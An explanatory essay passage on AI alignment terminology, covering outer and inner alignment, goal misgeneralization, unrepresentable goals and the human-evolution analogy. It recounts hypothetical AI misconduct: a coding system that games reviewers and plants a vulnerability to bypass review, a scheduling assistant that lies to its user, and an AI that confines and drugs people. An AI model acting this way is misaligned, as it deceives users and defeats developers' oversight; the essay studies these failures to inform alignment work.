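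Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that introduced "outer" and "inner" alignment, answered this question with definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. In the discussion with Wentworth, Hubinger explained that "infinite data" includes deployment data. Version B's training objective passes this test, because "left" stops being optimal once the data include the red ball on the right. The robot lacks what Hubinger calls objective robustness, meaning that the goal its behavior reveals no longer fits the training objective. Hubinger reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, models that run an internal search.

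Wentworth pointed out that infinite data do not determine a best policy unless one also specifies how often each situation occurs. For example, if a system predicts cancer from medical scans, the same scan could come from a patient with or without cancer. The best prediction depends on which is more common, and that may differ between training and deployment. Hubinger answered that for reinforcement learning one can ask for the best policy in the environment the system actually meets. But he conceded that the original reward might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. The pull-request case is difficult because the original reward might not be well defined there.

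Judging a reward function only on training data can let a harmful one pass. Another commenter considered the map without lava, with a reward function that gives 100 points for stepping on lava. This function is outer aligned if outer alignment means only that the reward encourages good behavior on the training map. If inner alignment means that the system does well by its reward function, then a robot that walks into lava whenever possible would be both outer and inner aligned.

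Wentworth later added a note conceding that much of the dispute was about definitions. Ngo and Hubinger, the note explains, treated generalization errors as inner failures whether or not the system contained an inner optimizer, and left them out of outer alignment. Wentworth accepted this as a reasonable way to divide up the problem, though with misleading names, and restated the argument:

(outer alignment) + (no generalization error) + (full optimization) ⇒ alignment

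In these terms, version B fails only on the second condition. Wentworth still held that mesa-optimizers are a problem in their own right only insofar as they exploit imperfect optimization. His view is compatible with inner search making generalization errors more common or more harmful, because the formula doesn't cover how likely its conditions for alignment are to be met.

### Which disagreements change the remedy?

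Applying the main positions to both teams' robots shows how much of the dispute is verbal.

| Position | First team: reward for the red ball | Second team: reward for the left ball |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's scheme based on objectives, and Ngo's scoring rule | Goal misgeneralization | Misspecified reward |
| Shah's scheme based on training feedback | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
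| Ngo's measure of how far rewards would have to change | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Hubinger's definitions | Failure of objective robustness | Outer misalignment |
| Wentworth's original argument | Outer misalignment | Outer misalignment |

The first team should add tables with the red ball on the right, and the second should do that and correct its formula. These remedies depend on the column, not the row, so people who know the reward formula and the training tables can agree on them even if they disagree about the label.

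A label on its own can mislead. "Outer misalignment" might lead the first team to rewrite a formula that is already correct, and "goal misgeneralization" might lead the second to add tables while keeping a formula that rewards the wrong ball. Inconsistent usage makes such mistakes more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes goal misspecification as often due to underspecification, whereas Shah and colleagues use underspecification to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "misspecification" when the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "misgeneralization" when the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Under these definitions, the pull-request system is a case of misspecification if its developers gave it the goal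 of getting merges, and of misgeneralization if they gave it the goal of writing useful code.

The disagreement over what counts as good feedback matters more in practice. If developers judge only outputs, they have nothing to correct in the feedback that the deceptive pull-request system received, so they must look for more revealing situations to train on. If feedback should also depend on the system's reasons, they need a way to inspect its reasoning during training. Shah notes that this second standard moves work traditionally called inner alignment into feedback design. The work is equally hard under either name, but a team that adopts the first standard might never attempt it.

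Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keeps both terms but allows a failure to have more than one diagnosis. Shah and colleagues distinguish an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, as in 2022. They also divide the reasons for misaligned behavior into incorrect training inputs, such as bad data or rewards, and flawed cognition with other causes, such as inductive biases. They warn that these "may not be clearly separable", and they list both for most of their example scenarios.

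One of the paper's examples is a new version of the pull-request case. The system's reward depends on how many of its pull requests the developers deploy, and it learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, when it has more permissions and less oversight, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The paper lists the incorrect input as rewards for code with subtle flaws, and the flawed cognition as the system's long-term goal of getting its code deployed.

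The paper describes the goal of getting code deployed and the goal of writing good code as both consistent with the training information. This is only roughly true, because a system that wants its code deployed can also earn reward for flawed code that gets past the reviewers. Better reviewing would remove this advantage, but it would also turn the example back into Shah's earlier version, where the programmers made no mistakes and the system still learned the wrong goal.

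## What happens when the agent cannot represent the intended goal?

Better feedback and more varied training help only if the system can represent what its designers want. The robot in version C cannot, because the red and blue balls look identical to its greyscale camera. It lifts the left ball, just like the robot in version B, which has a color camera.

### What the greyscale robot can earn

Suppose the red ball is on the left with probability q, independently on each table, and lifting it earns 1 point. A robot that goes by color earns 1 every time. The greyscale robot receives the same picture every time, so all it can do is go left with some fixed probability a. Its average reward is

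aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

This is linear in a, so the maximum is at one end of a's range. The best greyscale policy is "always left" if q is above one half and "always right" if q is below it, and it earns max(q, 1 − q).

| Probability that the red ball is on the left | Best greyscale robot | Best color robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The top row describes the original training tables, where the greyscale camera doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The bottom row describes what happens if the designers start placing the balls at random. The robot in version B loses half its reward by going left, and it can learn to use color instead. The robot in version C keeps getting half the reward however long it trains.

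Moving the balls therefore fixes version B but only reveals the problem in version C. Training reward can expose the camera's limit only if training contains distinguishing situations, and a few of them may not be enough. At q = 0.99, a robot that scores 0.99 could be mistaken for one that occasionally drops a ball. There is also a 37% chance that none of a hundred training tables would have the red ball on the right.

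### Inputs, policies and concepts

A larger network would not help the greyscale robot, which needs a better camera. But a goal can be unrepresentable even when the inputs contain all the necessary information.

Suppose a robot has a color camera and a light sensor, and its designers want the red ball when a lamp is on and the blue ball when it is off. Let c be +1 if the red ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let l be +1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off. The correct ball is on the left exactly when c × l = 1. Now suppose that the robot can only use a weighted sum, and goes left when

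w₁c + w₂l + b > 0

No weights give the right answer in all four situations, because going left in both situations where it should requires b > 0, while going right in the other two requires b ≤ 0. The best such rule is right in three of the four. The obstacle here is the hypothesis class, which the engineers could fix by adding c × l as a third term, without changing the sensors. The flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe has the same kind of gap. It has no feature for daytime legs, so it cannot choose the flight with the fewest.

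A third obstacle is that the system may have no concept that matches the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that models the world using classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as basic objects, its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the states and objects in an agent's model of its environment.

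In the lamp example, it is clear which policy is right, but after an ontological crisis, no policy is right until someone decides what the old goal means in the new model.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, a map φ from new states to old ones gives each new state the value U(φ(state)). The map may be probabilistic. To find it, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about what actions will do and what the agent will observe.

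In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. The agent's goal therefore remained the right-hand end, as one would hope. If its goal had been the third of the four positions, the same map would have given the fourth of the five a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about a half, which is a less obvious answer. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

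An agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal that refers only to its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

Wentworth describes a similar difficulty in translating a person's goals into an AI's model in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). The post treats a human as an agent whose preferences depend on latent variables, which are quantities in the person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone might want a friend to be happy but observe only what the friend says and does. An AI with a different model may have no variable that corresponds to "happy" as this person understands it. Some latent variables may not correspond to anything in the physical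 world. If a person wants the ghost in their attic to be left in peace, an AI with an accurate model of the attic will have no variable for the ghost.

An agent needs the right concept to have the intended goal, but training must also attach the agent's goal to that concept. How much a missing concept matters also depends on how many of a person's goals rely on it. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts will probably still care for their family much as before.

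### Goals that a reward cannot express

Sometimes the agent could do exactly what its designers want, but no reward of the usual form can express it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, chooses a task and then has to express it as a reward for a learning agent, Bob. They note that Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent, but their results concern whether she can express the task as a reward, not Bob's limits.

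A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always going left, right, up or down, and an agent could easily follow any of them. But no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. A reward that also depended on the agent's previous move could be higher when the agent repeats that move.

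Another of their examples can be restated with the two balls. A robot with a color camera visits two tables, and its designers want it to lift the red ball at one and the blue ball at the other, in either order. Let u_R and u_B be the rewards for lifting red and blue at the first table, and v_R and v_B the rewards at the second. Then

(u_R + v_B) + (u_B + v_R) = (u_R + v_R) + (u_B + v_B)

The left side adds the total rewards of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds those of the two unacceptable ones, "red twice" and "blue twice". The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

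The practical damage is limited here. The designers could reward red at the first table and blue at the second, and the robot would behave acceptably, although "blue, then red" would score badly for no good reason. The problem is more serious if they need the reward to rank policies correctly, for instance to compare several trained robots.

Tasks that no reward can express are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less similar to one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires knowledge of the environment. Some tasks can be expressed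 in each of two environments, but only with a different reward in each. A reward that is perfect in training may therefore misstate the task after a distribution shift.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and explains that no Markov reward can make one policy more valuable than the other. Version B has the same structure, since "left" and "red" differ only on tables that never occurred in training.

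The other limits depend on the form of the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made up of several numbers instead of one can characterize any set of deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random). This changes only how the designers can describe the task, so the robot does not need a new camera or a larger network. If the designers must use a single-number reward that misdescribes the task, the result is reward misspecification, not an unrepresentable goal.

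### What a learner settles on when the truth is out of reach

Statisticians have studied learning with the wrong hypothesis class for decades, mostly for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with prior weights on the hypotheses and updates them as data arrive, and the updated weights form the posterior distribution. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) dropped the usual assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior still narrows to a limited set of hypotheses as data accumulate. This set depends on the model, the hypotheses the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the data.

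*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average of log(true probability / probability under the hypothesis) over real data, so a small value means the hypothesis predicts the data nearly as well as the true distribution would.

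For the greyscale robot, let a hypothesis be a probability p that the red ball is on the left. Since the picture is always the same, p has to be the same for every table. Minimizing the divergence is equivalent to minimizing the average penalty

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = q. If the red ball was on the left in 90% of training tables, the robot ends up 90% confident that it is on the left of any table. That figure is correct on average, but it doesn't depend on which table the robot is facing. More tables would only bring p closer to 0.9. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally cannot remove the effect of a misspecified model.

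The best fit also depends on how the training procedure measures fit. Many measures give the same answer if the class contains the truth but, as Jewson notes, different answers if it does not. Suppose the penalty is the absolute error. A prediction of 0.9 then receives a penalty of 0.1 when the red ball is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right, and the greyscale robot's best prediction is p = 1, not 0.9. With a color camera, both penalties would lead the robot to predict 1 when the red ball is on the left and 0 when it is on the right.

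The posterior may never converge, unlike when the model is correct, and Berk gives an example of this. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the red ball is on the left 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the truth is 50%. The two are equally far from the truth. If they start with equal weight and the red ball has been on the left L times in n tables, the odds in favor of the 90% hypothesis are 9^(2L − n) to 1. The exponent is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 at each table. After 10,000 tables it is typically around 100 or −100, so the learner is practically certain of one hypothesis. But the exponent keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner will eventually be just as certain of the other.

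In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show a more surprising way that Bayesian learning can go wrong. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus random noise. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero, and the simplest model they gave the learner contained that prediction. More complex models added terms, up to the 50th power of x in one experiment.

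The models were wrong only about the noise, because they assumed it had the same variance everywhere. The points at zero break this assumption, although they lie exactly on the line the learner should find. With 100 data points, the Bayesian learner fitted a wiggly curve that predicted badly. As the sample grew, its posterior shifted towards ever more complex models. Once Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, standard Bayesian learning worked very well.

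The result does not contradict the theorems about convergence to the best fit, because those rely on conditions that this example doesn't meet. Part of the explanation is that a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses. When every hypothesis is wrong, the mixture can assign higher probability to the data than the best single hypothesis does, even though the mixture's central prediction is worse. They propose raising the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that comes from the data, to a power below 1, which makes the learner slower to abandon its prior. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, uses the data to set this power. Here it set the power to about 0.4 and gave good predictions. They demonstrate the problem by simulation and say that further study is needed to determine whether it occurs with real data.

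This result matters for goals because a learner that can represent the right goal can still fail to find it if it is wrong about something else. Suppose a robot infers what people want from their actions, and the right goal is among its hypotheses. If it wrongly assumes that people are equally careful at all times, it could settle on a much more complicated goal that happens to fit their mistakes.

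### The best fit as a proxy goal

The best policy available to the greyscale robot competently pursues a proxy goal. The robot lifts the left ball every time, as smoothly as a robot whose goal was to lift the left ball. An observer who sees only the training tables would find no sign that this policy was second best.

When an agent cannot represent the intended goal, the proxy goal it learns depends on how often each situation occurs in training. Suppose two teams use the same greyscale robot and the same correct reward, but the red ball is on the left in 90% of the first team's tables and 10% of the second's. If training finds the best available policy, the first robot learns "left" and the second learns "right". With color cameras, both would learn "red" whatever the mixture of tables, because that policy is best on every table.

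A single failure can also have two causes. If the first team's greyscale robot moves to the second team's tables, its average reward falls to 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Retraining on the new tables would teach it to go right and raise the reward to 0.9, but gaining the last 0.1 would require a color camera. A developer who saw that improvement might well conclude that the robot could represent the intended goal and needed only a little more training.

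### Detecting a missing goal

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried to make a robot recognize when a person wants something outside its hypothesis class. Their robot is an arm with seven joints that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. It infers the person's goal from demonstrations, and each possible goal is a set of weights θ on three features of the cup's path: how efficient the motion is, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. The robot assumes that a person chooses a path x with probability

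P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

where Φ(x) lists the path's features and θ·Φ(x) is its total cost. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow that cost. At β = 0 they choose at random, and a very large β means they almost always choose the cheapest path.

Most methods fix β in advance, so they treat every demonstration as evidence for one of the available goals. Bobu and colleagues infer β along with θ. If every θ fits the demonstration only when β is low, the person appears to be acting almost at random under every goal the robot considers, which suggests that the real goal is not among them. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

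Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct goal. When they were told to keep it away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every goal. The researchers assumed that the robot knew where people and objects were, so it had the inputs it needed but could not represent the goal.

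The method failed when the person started from a different position, although the cup's route began and ended in the same places as before. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a shorter route that ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations were in effect distinguishing situations, and they correctly gave low confidence.

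A false alarm also occurred when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. Most people lowered it gradually, but the ideal path under the robot's formula goes straight down and then along the tabletop. A single demonstration therefore looked careless, and the robot could not clearly identify the goal, even though it was one the robot could represent. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the goal correctly.

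The same calculation for the greyscale robot shows why the method fails to detect some missing goals. Suppose the robot records a person who always lifts the red ball, and it considers the goal "lift the left ball". If achieving that goal is worth 1 and missing it 0, the robot models the person as choosing the left ball with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). The best estimate of β is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the fraction of tables with the red ball on the left. When the red ball is equally often on each side, β is 0 and the robot has good reason to suspect a missing goal. At q = 0.9, β is about 2.2, and the person appears to want the left ball but to be slightly careless. As q approaches 1, β grows without limit. The robot would be most confident in the wrong goal when the red ball is always on the left, and on those tables the training reward can't distinguish "lift the red ball" from "lift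 the left ball" either.

Bobu and colleagues also tested corrections, with 12 participants who pushed the arm while it was moving. To estimate its confidence, the robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it could represent. A much harder push than necessary suggests that the person was trying to change something else. In one task, participants tried to turn a tilted cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. With a standard method that used a fixed β, the robot instead changed the weight it gave to the distance to the table. Estimating β significantly reduced this unintended learning, but did not teach the robot to hold the cup upright. When the robot did have the relevant feature, estimating β made no significant difference.

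These robots had very few features. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with a more expressive class of goals, because it will usually contain some goal that fits a demonstration fairly well, and whatever doesn't fit will look like noise. This is discouraging for large neural networks, which are very expressive. The only solution Bobu and colleagues see is much more human input, varied enough that eventually no single wrong goal fits all of it.

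### Is version C goal misgeneralization?

The two 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralization classify the greyscale robot differently. When the red ball is on the right, the robot still goes for the left ball as directly as before and scores 0. This behavior meets the definition given by Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues also require that quick tuning could make the system do the intended task well in the new setting. If it could not, they call theّ result a capability generalization failure.

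Their label is an awkward fit, since the robot has not lost any skill. The label also groups this robot with the agent that got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view.

Whether the capability clause is met depends on how we describe the new setting. If the red ball is on the right of every new table, a little tuning would teach the robot to go right, and it would then lift the red ball every time. Under a literal reading of the definition, the robot is capable of the intended task, so its original mistake is goal misgeneralization. If the red ball is on the right of only half the new tables, no tuning can raise the robot's score above one half, so the clause rules out goal misgeneralization. If it is on the right of 90% of them, the tuned robot would score 0.9, and the definition doesn't specify whether that counts as doing the task well.

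One argument for including version C is that it is just as dangerous as version B. Shah and colleagues single out goal misgeneralization because competent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than random behavior. Their sphere-visiting agent lost a lot of reward by following a misleading partner, when it would have lost little or none by doing nothing. This harm depends on what a system does, whether or not it could have learned the intended goal. If developers classify competent failures as "capability failures", they may take them less seriously. The clause about what a system could have learned is also hard to check. Anyone can look up whether a camera records color, but it is much harder to establish what a large network could learn to do with a little more training.

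The case for excluding it is that the remedies for goal misgeneralization don't help. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but with it the greyscale robot would still be right only half the time. They also suggest keeping all the policies that fit the training data and deferring to a human whenever these disagree. In version B, "left" and "red" both fit the data but disagree when the red ball is on the right, so the robot would stop and ask. In version C, the new table produces exactly the same picture as the old ones. Every policy that always went left on that picture in training will go left again, and the robot will lift the blue ball without asking.

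The clause is also worth keeping because it picks out systems that could have done what people wanted. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user, Alice. During the pandemic, the assistant represents her preference for meeting by video call, but it persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Researchers who examined the assistant's internal workings might find that preference and could penalize the deception. Examining the greyscale robot in the same way would not reveal which ball is red.

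On balance, Langosco and colleagues' definition is better for recording what happened, because it does not require guessing what the system might have learned. But it leaves out information that developers need to choose a remedy, so a report of such a failure should also state whether the system could have represented the intended goal. A team that knows only that its robot goes left will probably collect more tables. If the team also knows that the camera is greyscale, it can replace the camera first so that the robot can learn from the new tables.

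## Is human evolution a case of goal misgeneralization?

Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, yet people use contraception. Alignment researchers often cite this as a natural example of a capable system pursuing something other than the objective that shaped it. They disagree about whether it shows a proxy goal, a wrong objective or a goal that nobody could represent.

### Inclusive fitness

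In simplified form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology*, an individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive output plus that of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. The second part explains how altruism towards relatives can evolve. It does so when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the relative and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. If a woman gives up having two children to help her sister, the sister must have more than four extra children for the sacrifice to pay off. People rarely use contraception for that purpose, and if they simply end up with fewer descendants, their inclusive fitness falls.

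Treating inclusive fitness as evolution's training reward is questionable. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual as maximising*, notes that biologists have not formally established the common belief that selection makes individuals act as if they maximized inclusive fitness. The blog post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the comparison between fitness and a training reward, and concludes that if the analogy with evolution holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. For example, if selection favored sexual desire itself, people who use contraception are still doing what it favored.

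### Proxy goals or a wrong objective

Langosco and colleagues accept fitness as the objective and use humans to illustrate how proxy goals arise. People tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing the number of their descendants. A hard objective in a complex environment has many such proxies, and these are often simpler to optimize or give more frequent feedback. Eating, for example, is rewarding right away, while having grandchildren takes decades. Proxies can also be useful. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

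Wentworth's definition of an objective includes the training environment, and Wentworth calls birth control a failure of the objective. Our ancestors had no birth control, so wanting it didn't reduce their fitness, and even a perfectly fit ancestral human might have wanted it. Masturbation, however, was always possible. Wentworth presumes that it slightly reduced fitness and that a perfectly optimized human probably wouldn't do it, which makes it a failure of optimization.

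One commenter, who admitted to guessing, suggested that masturbation could be part of the optimum for reproduction. Sperm cells don't live long, so masturbating when sex is not an option wastes nothing, and getting rid of old cells might even make later children healthier. If so, Wentworth would need another example.

Birth control is an inner failure under Ngo's rule of scoring the behavior on the original objective, so the disagreement with Wentworth is the same as the one over version B of the two-ball example.

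Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires low reward in the new environment, and it is debatable whether humans meet that condition. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species commonly abandoned reproduction, we would expect to find the ruins of several that had died out. The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. With more than eight billion people, the species scores very high compared with its ancestors, even though a couple with one child scores low compared with what they could have achieved.

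### A concept nobody had

Alignment researcher Nate Soares thinks the term is wrong for a different reason. He argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that primates had no concept of inclusive fitness to misgeneralize. What they pursued had never been connected to a representation of fitness, so they were not extending that idea badly when they encountered condoms and junk food. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which observes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century and that our brains do not check whether sex could produce a child before making it pleasurable.

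Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that selection had almost no chance of giving people the goal of pursuing genetic fitness. Selection can only act on traits that vary within a population, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none valued it more than others did. Pope also quotes a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which explains that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness. To pursue fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of both, which the genome would have had to specify.

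In this respect, our ancestors were like the greyscale robot, whose inputs left out what the goal depended on. But a modern person can learn about inclusive fitness from a textbook and work out how to have more descendants, so lacking the concept no longer prevents people from pursuing the goal.

Most people who learn about inclusive genetic fitness still don't adopt it as their goal. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to kill them and replace them with an entity that would use their atoms to promote their genes' inclusive fitness as effectively as possible. Anyone whose goal was fitness should be delighted to accept, but Soares would refuse, and presumably so would nearly everyone else. Lack of the concept may explain how people came to have other goals, but not why they keep those goals after learning it.

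### Soares's two AIs

Soares is mainly concerned with AI, and the post on terminology compares two hypothetical systems. In training, both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles, so both appear to be trying to make people happy.

One of the two systems pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours only in ordinary cases. Once it is powerful enough, it shuts each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other system has a mixture of goals, such as desires for energy and memory, but happiness was never one of them. In training, these goals happened to balance so that its behavior made people happy. After deployment, when it is more capable, the balance shifts and it spends most of its resources on those goals. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, but more so for the second, which is the one primates resemble.

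Soares says the two problems need different solutions. To solve the first, developers have to make the system's concept match theirs even in extreme situations. To solve the second, they have to get the system to care about one particular concept.

Soares warns that confusing the two problems makes both easier to dismiss. Many people assume that a smarter AI would know what we mean by "happy", and Soares agrees that it probably would. He says that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count. But developers could reward a system for making people happy, separately teach it what people mean by happiness, and still find that it pursues a very different concept from the one it can explain. In the same way, people can understand inclusive fitness without pursuing it.

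### Replies to Soares

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the term in the comments. He takes generalization to be whatever determines how a system acts in situations outside its training, and the "mis" to reflect the programmer's view of the result. Another commenter worried that "misgeneralization" still suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize. They proposed "malgeneralization" instead, but admitted people might take it to mean something malicious. Byrnes's defense works better for AI than for evolution, because evolution had no programmer and therefore no intended behavior to compare with ours.

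Lauro Langosco objected that the first system is a case of misspecification and only the second is misgeneralization. If developers reward an agent for making people happy and it does so in a way they didn't intend, the agent is still doing well on the training objective.

That depends on how the reward function would score the people in the cells. A sensor that measures pleasure might give them a high score, which would support Langosco's diagnosis. If the reward came from human judges who were free to object, the score would be low, and the first system would also be a case of goal misgeneralization. Soares's story doesn't specify the reward function, so it has the same gap as the pull-request case. Another commenter thought it mattered whether the people in the cells were really happy.

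Others saw no sharp difference between the two systems. One commenter argued that both had acquired the wrong goal, and that a single distorted concept of happiness differs from a thousand separate desires only in degree. Whether something counts as one "clean" goal also depends on the concepts used to describe it.

Brown and Young's maze agents support this objection. An agent trained to reach a red diamond gives some value to red and some to diamonds. We could describe the same preferences as a slightly wrong concept of the target, which gives partial credit to anything red, or as two separate desires that both lead the agent to the target in training. Soares's distinction may still be useful for systems at either extreme, and Soares allows that one system could have both problems.

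### What a genome can specify

Giving a brain a particular goal can be hard even when the brain has the relevant concept. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that a genome could not directly attach a motive to most of the concepts people have.

Turner begins with an AI that its designers want to value trees. They expect the AI to learn a concept of "tree". Before training, though, they don't know which parts of the network will encode that concept, so they can't yet write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks a very similar problem applies to the genome and a concept such as death. The genome can influence how the whole brain develops, but it can't hardwire a circuit that becomes active exactly when a person thinks about dying.

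The genome can, however, connect circuits to the senses, because nerve cells from the eye arrive in predictable places. It could therefore build a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward. Learned concepts might also form in predictable places, but Turner points out that the functional areas of the brain develop very differently in people born blind. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet they care about other people too.

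Turner's latest estimate was a 3% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, after estimates of 4% and 8%. Some commenters thought this was too low. One noted that organisms regulated hunger and avoided danger long before complex brains evolved, so the genome could use internal signals such as hunger to connect new learning systems to the older systems. Another proposed that a simple inborn circuit could pick out the right learned circuit early in development and then hand over to it, as in imprinting, where a young bird becomes attached to whatever it sees at the right moment.

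These replies make it plausible that selection could give people a fairly direct desire for food or family. They don't extend to inclusive fitness, because our ancestors had neither an internal signal for it nor a learned concept of it.

### Pope's objections to the analogy

Pope accepts that people don't pursue inclusive fitness but denies that this tells us much about AI. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) compares three levels of learning in humans and AIs.

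| Role | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Network weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Brain activity | Network activations |

Training an AI adjusts its weights directly, whereas natural selection mostly adjusts the genome, and each generation must relearn its skills and values. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs". Goal misgeneralization involves one system that learns in one environment and then acts in another, but no human learned in the ancestral environment and then acted in the modern one.

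Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of a human value that went wrong in the modern environment. Pope explains the desire for ice cream as ordinary reinforcement learning. Ancestors who ate sugary, fatty and salty food tended to have more children, so selection favored brain circuits that reward eating it. Those circuits reward modern people for eating ice cream, so they learn to seek more. Pope's lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions, which may be difficult when the reward function is learned and nobody knows exactly what it rewards.

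The same explanation changes how we classify contraception. Sex with contraception looks like goal misgeneralization if fitness is the training reward, but like specification gaming if pleasure is. The brain's reward circuits respond to sex whether or not it can lead to a child, so sex with contraception adds little to fitness but still produces a lot of the reward that trains a person's brain. That reward is a misspecified proxy for fitness, much like the points for targets in CoastRunners.

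Pope's 2022 post contains a better human example of goal misgeneralization. Suppose a button would stimulate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it, acting on values they had learned in earlier situations even though pressing the button would bring more reward. Here a single brain learns in one environment and acts in another, as the definition requires. If the training reward is whatever activates the brain's reward circuits, people who refuse are failing to pursue it, although hardly anyone would want them to press the button.

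### How much weight the example can bear

People still disagree about the analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on it instead of evidence to argue that future AIs will have preferences very different from ours. In 2023, Pope had gone further, arguing that if we understand why something happened in human evolution, and the cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That exchange was about the speed of progress, but the objection applies equally to goals, since a known difference between two cases weakens an analogy without making it worthless.

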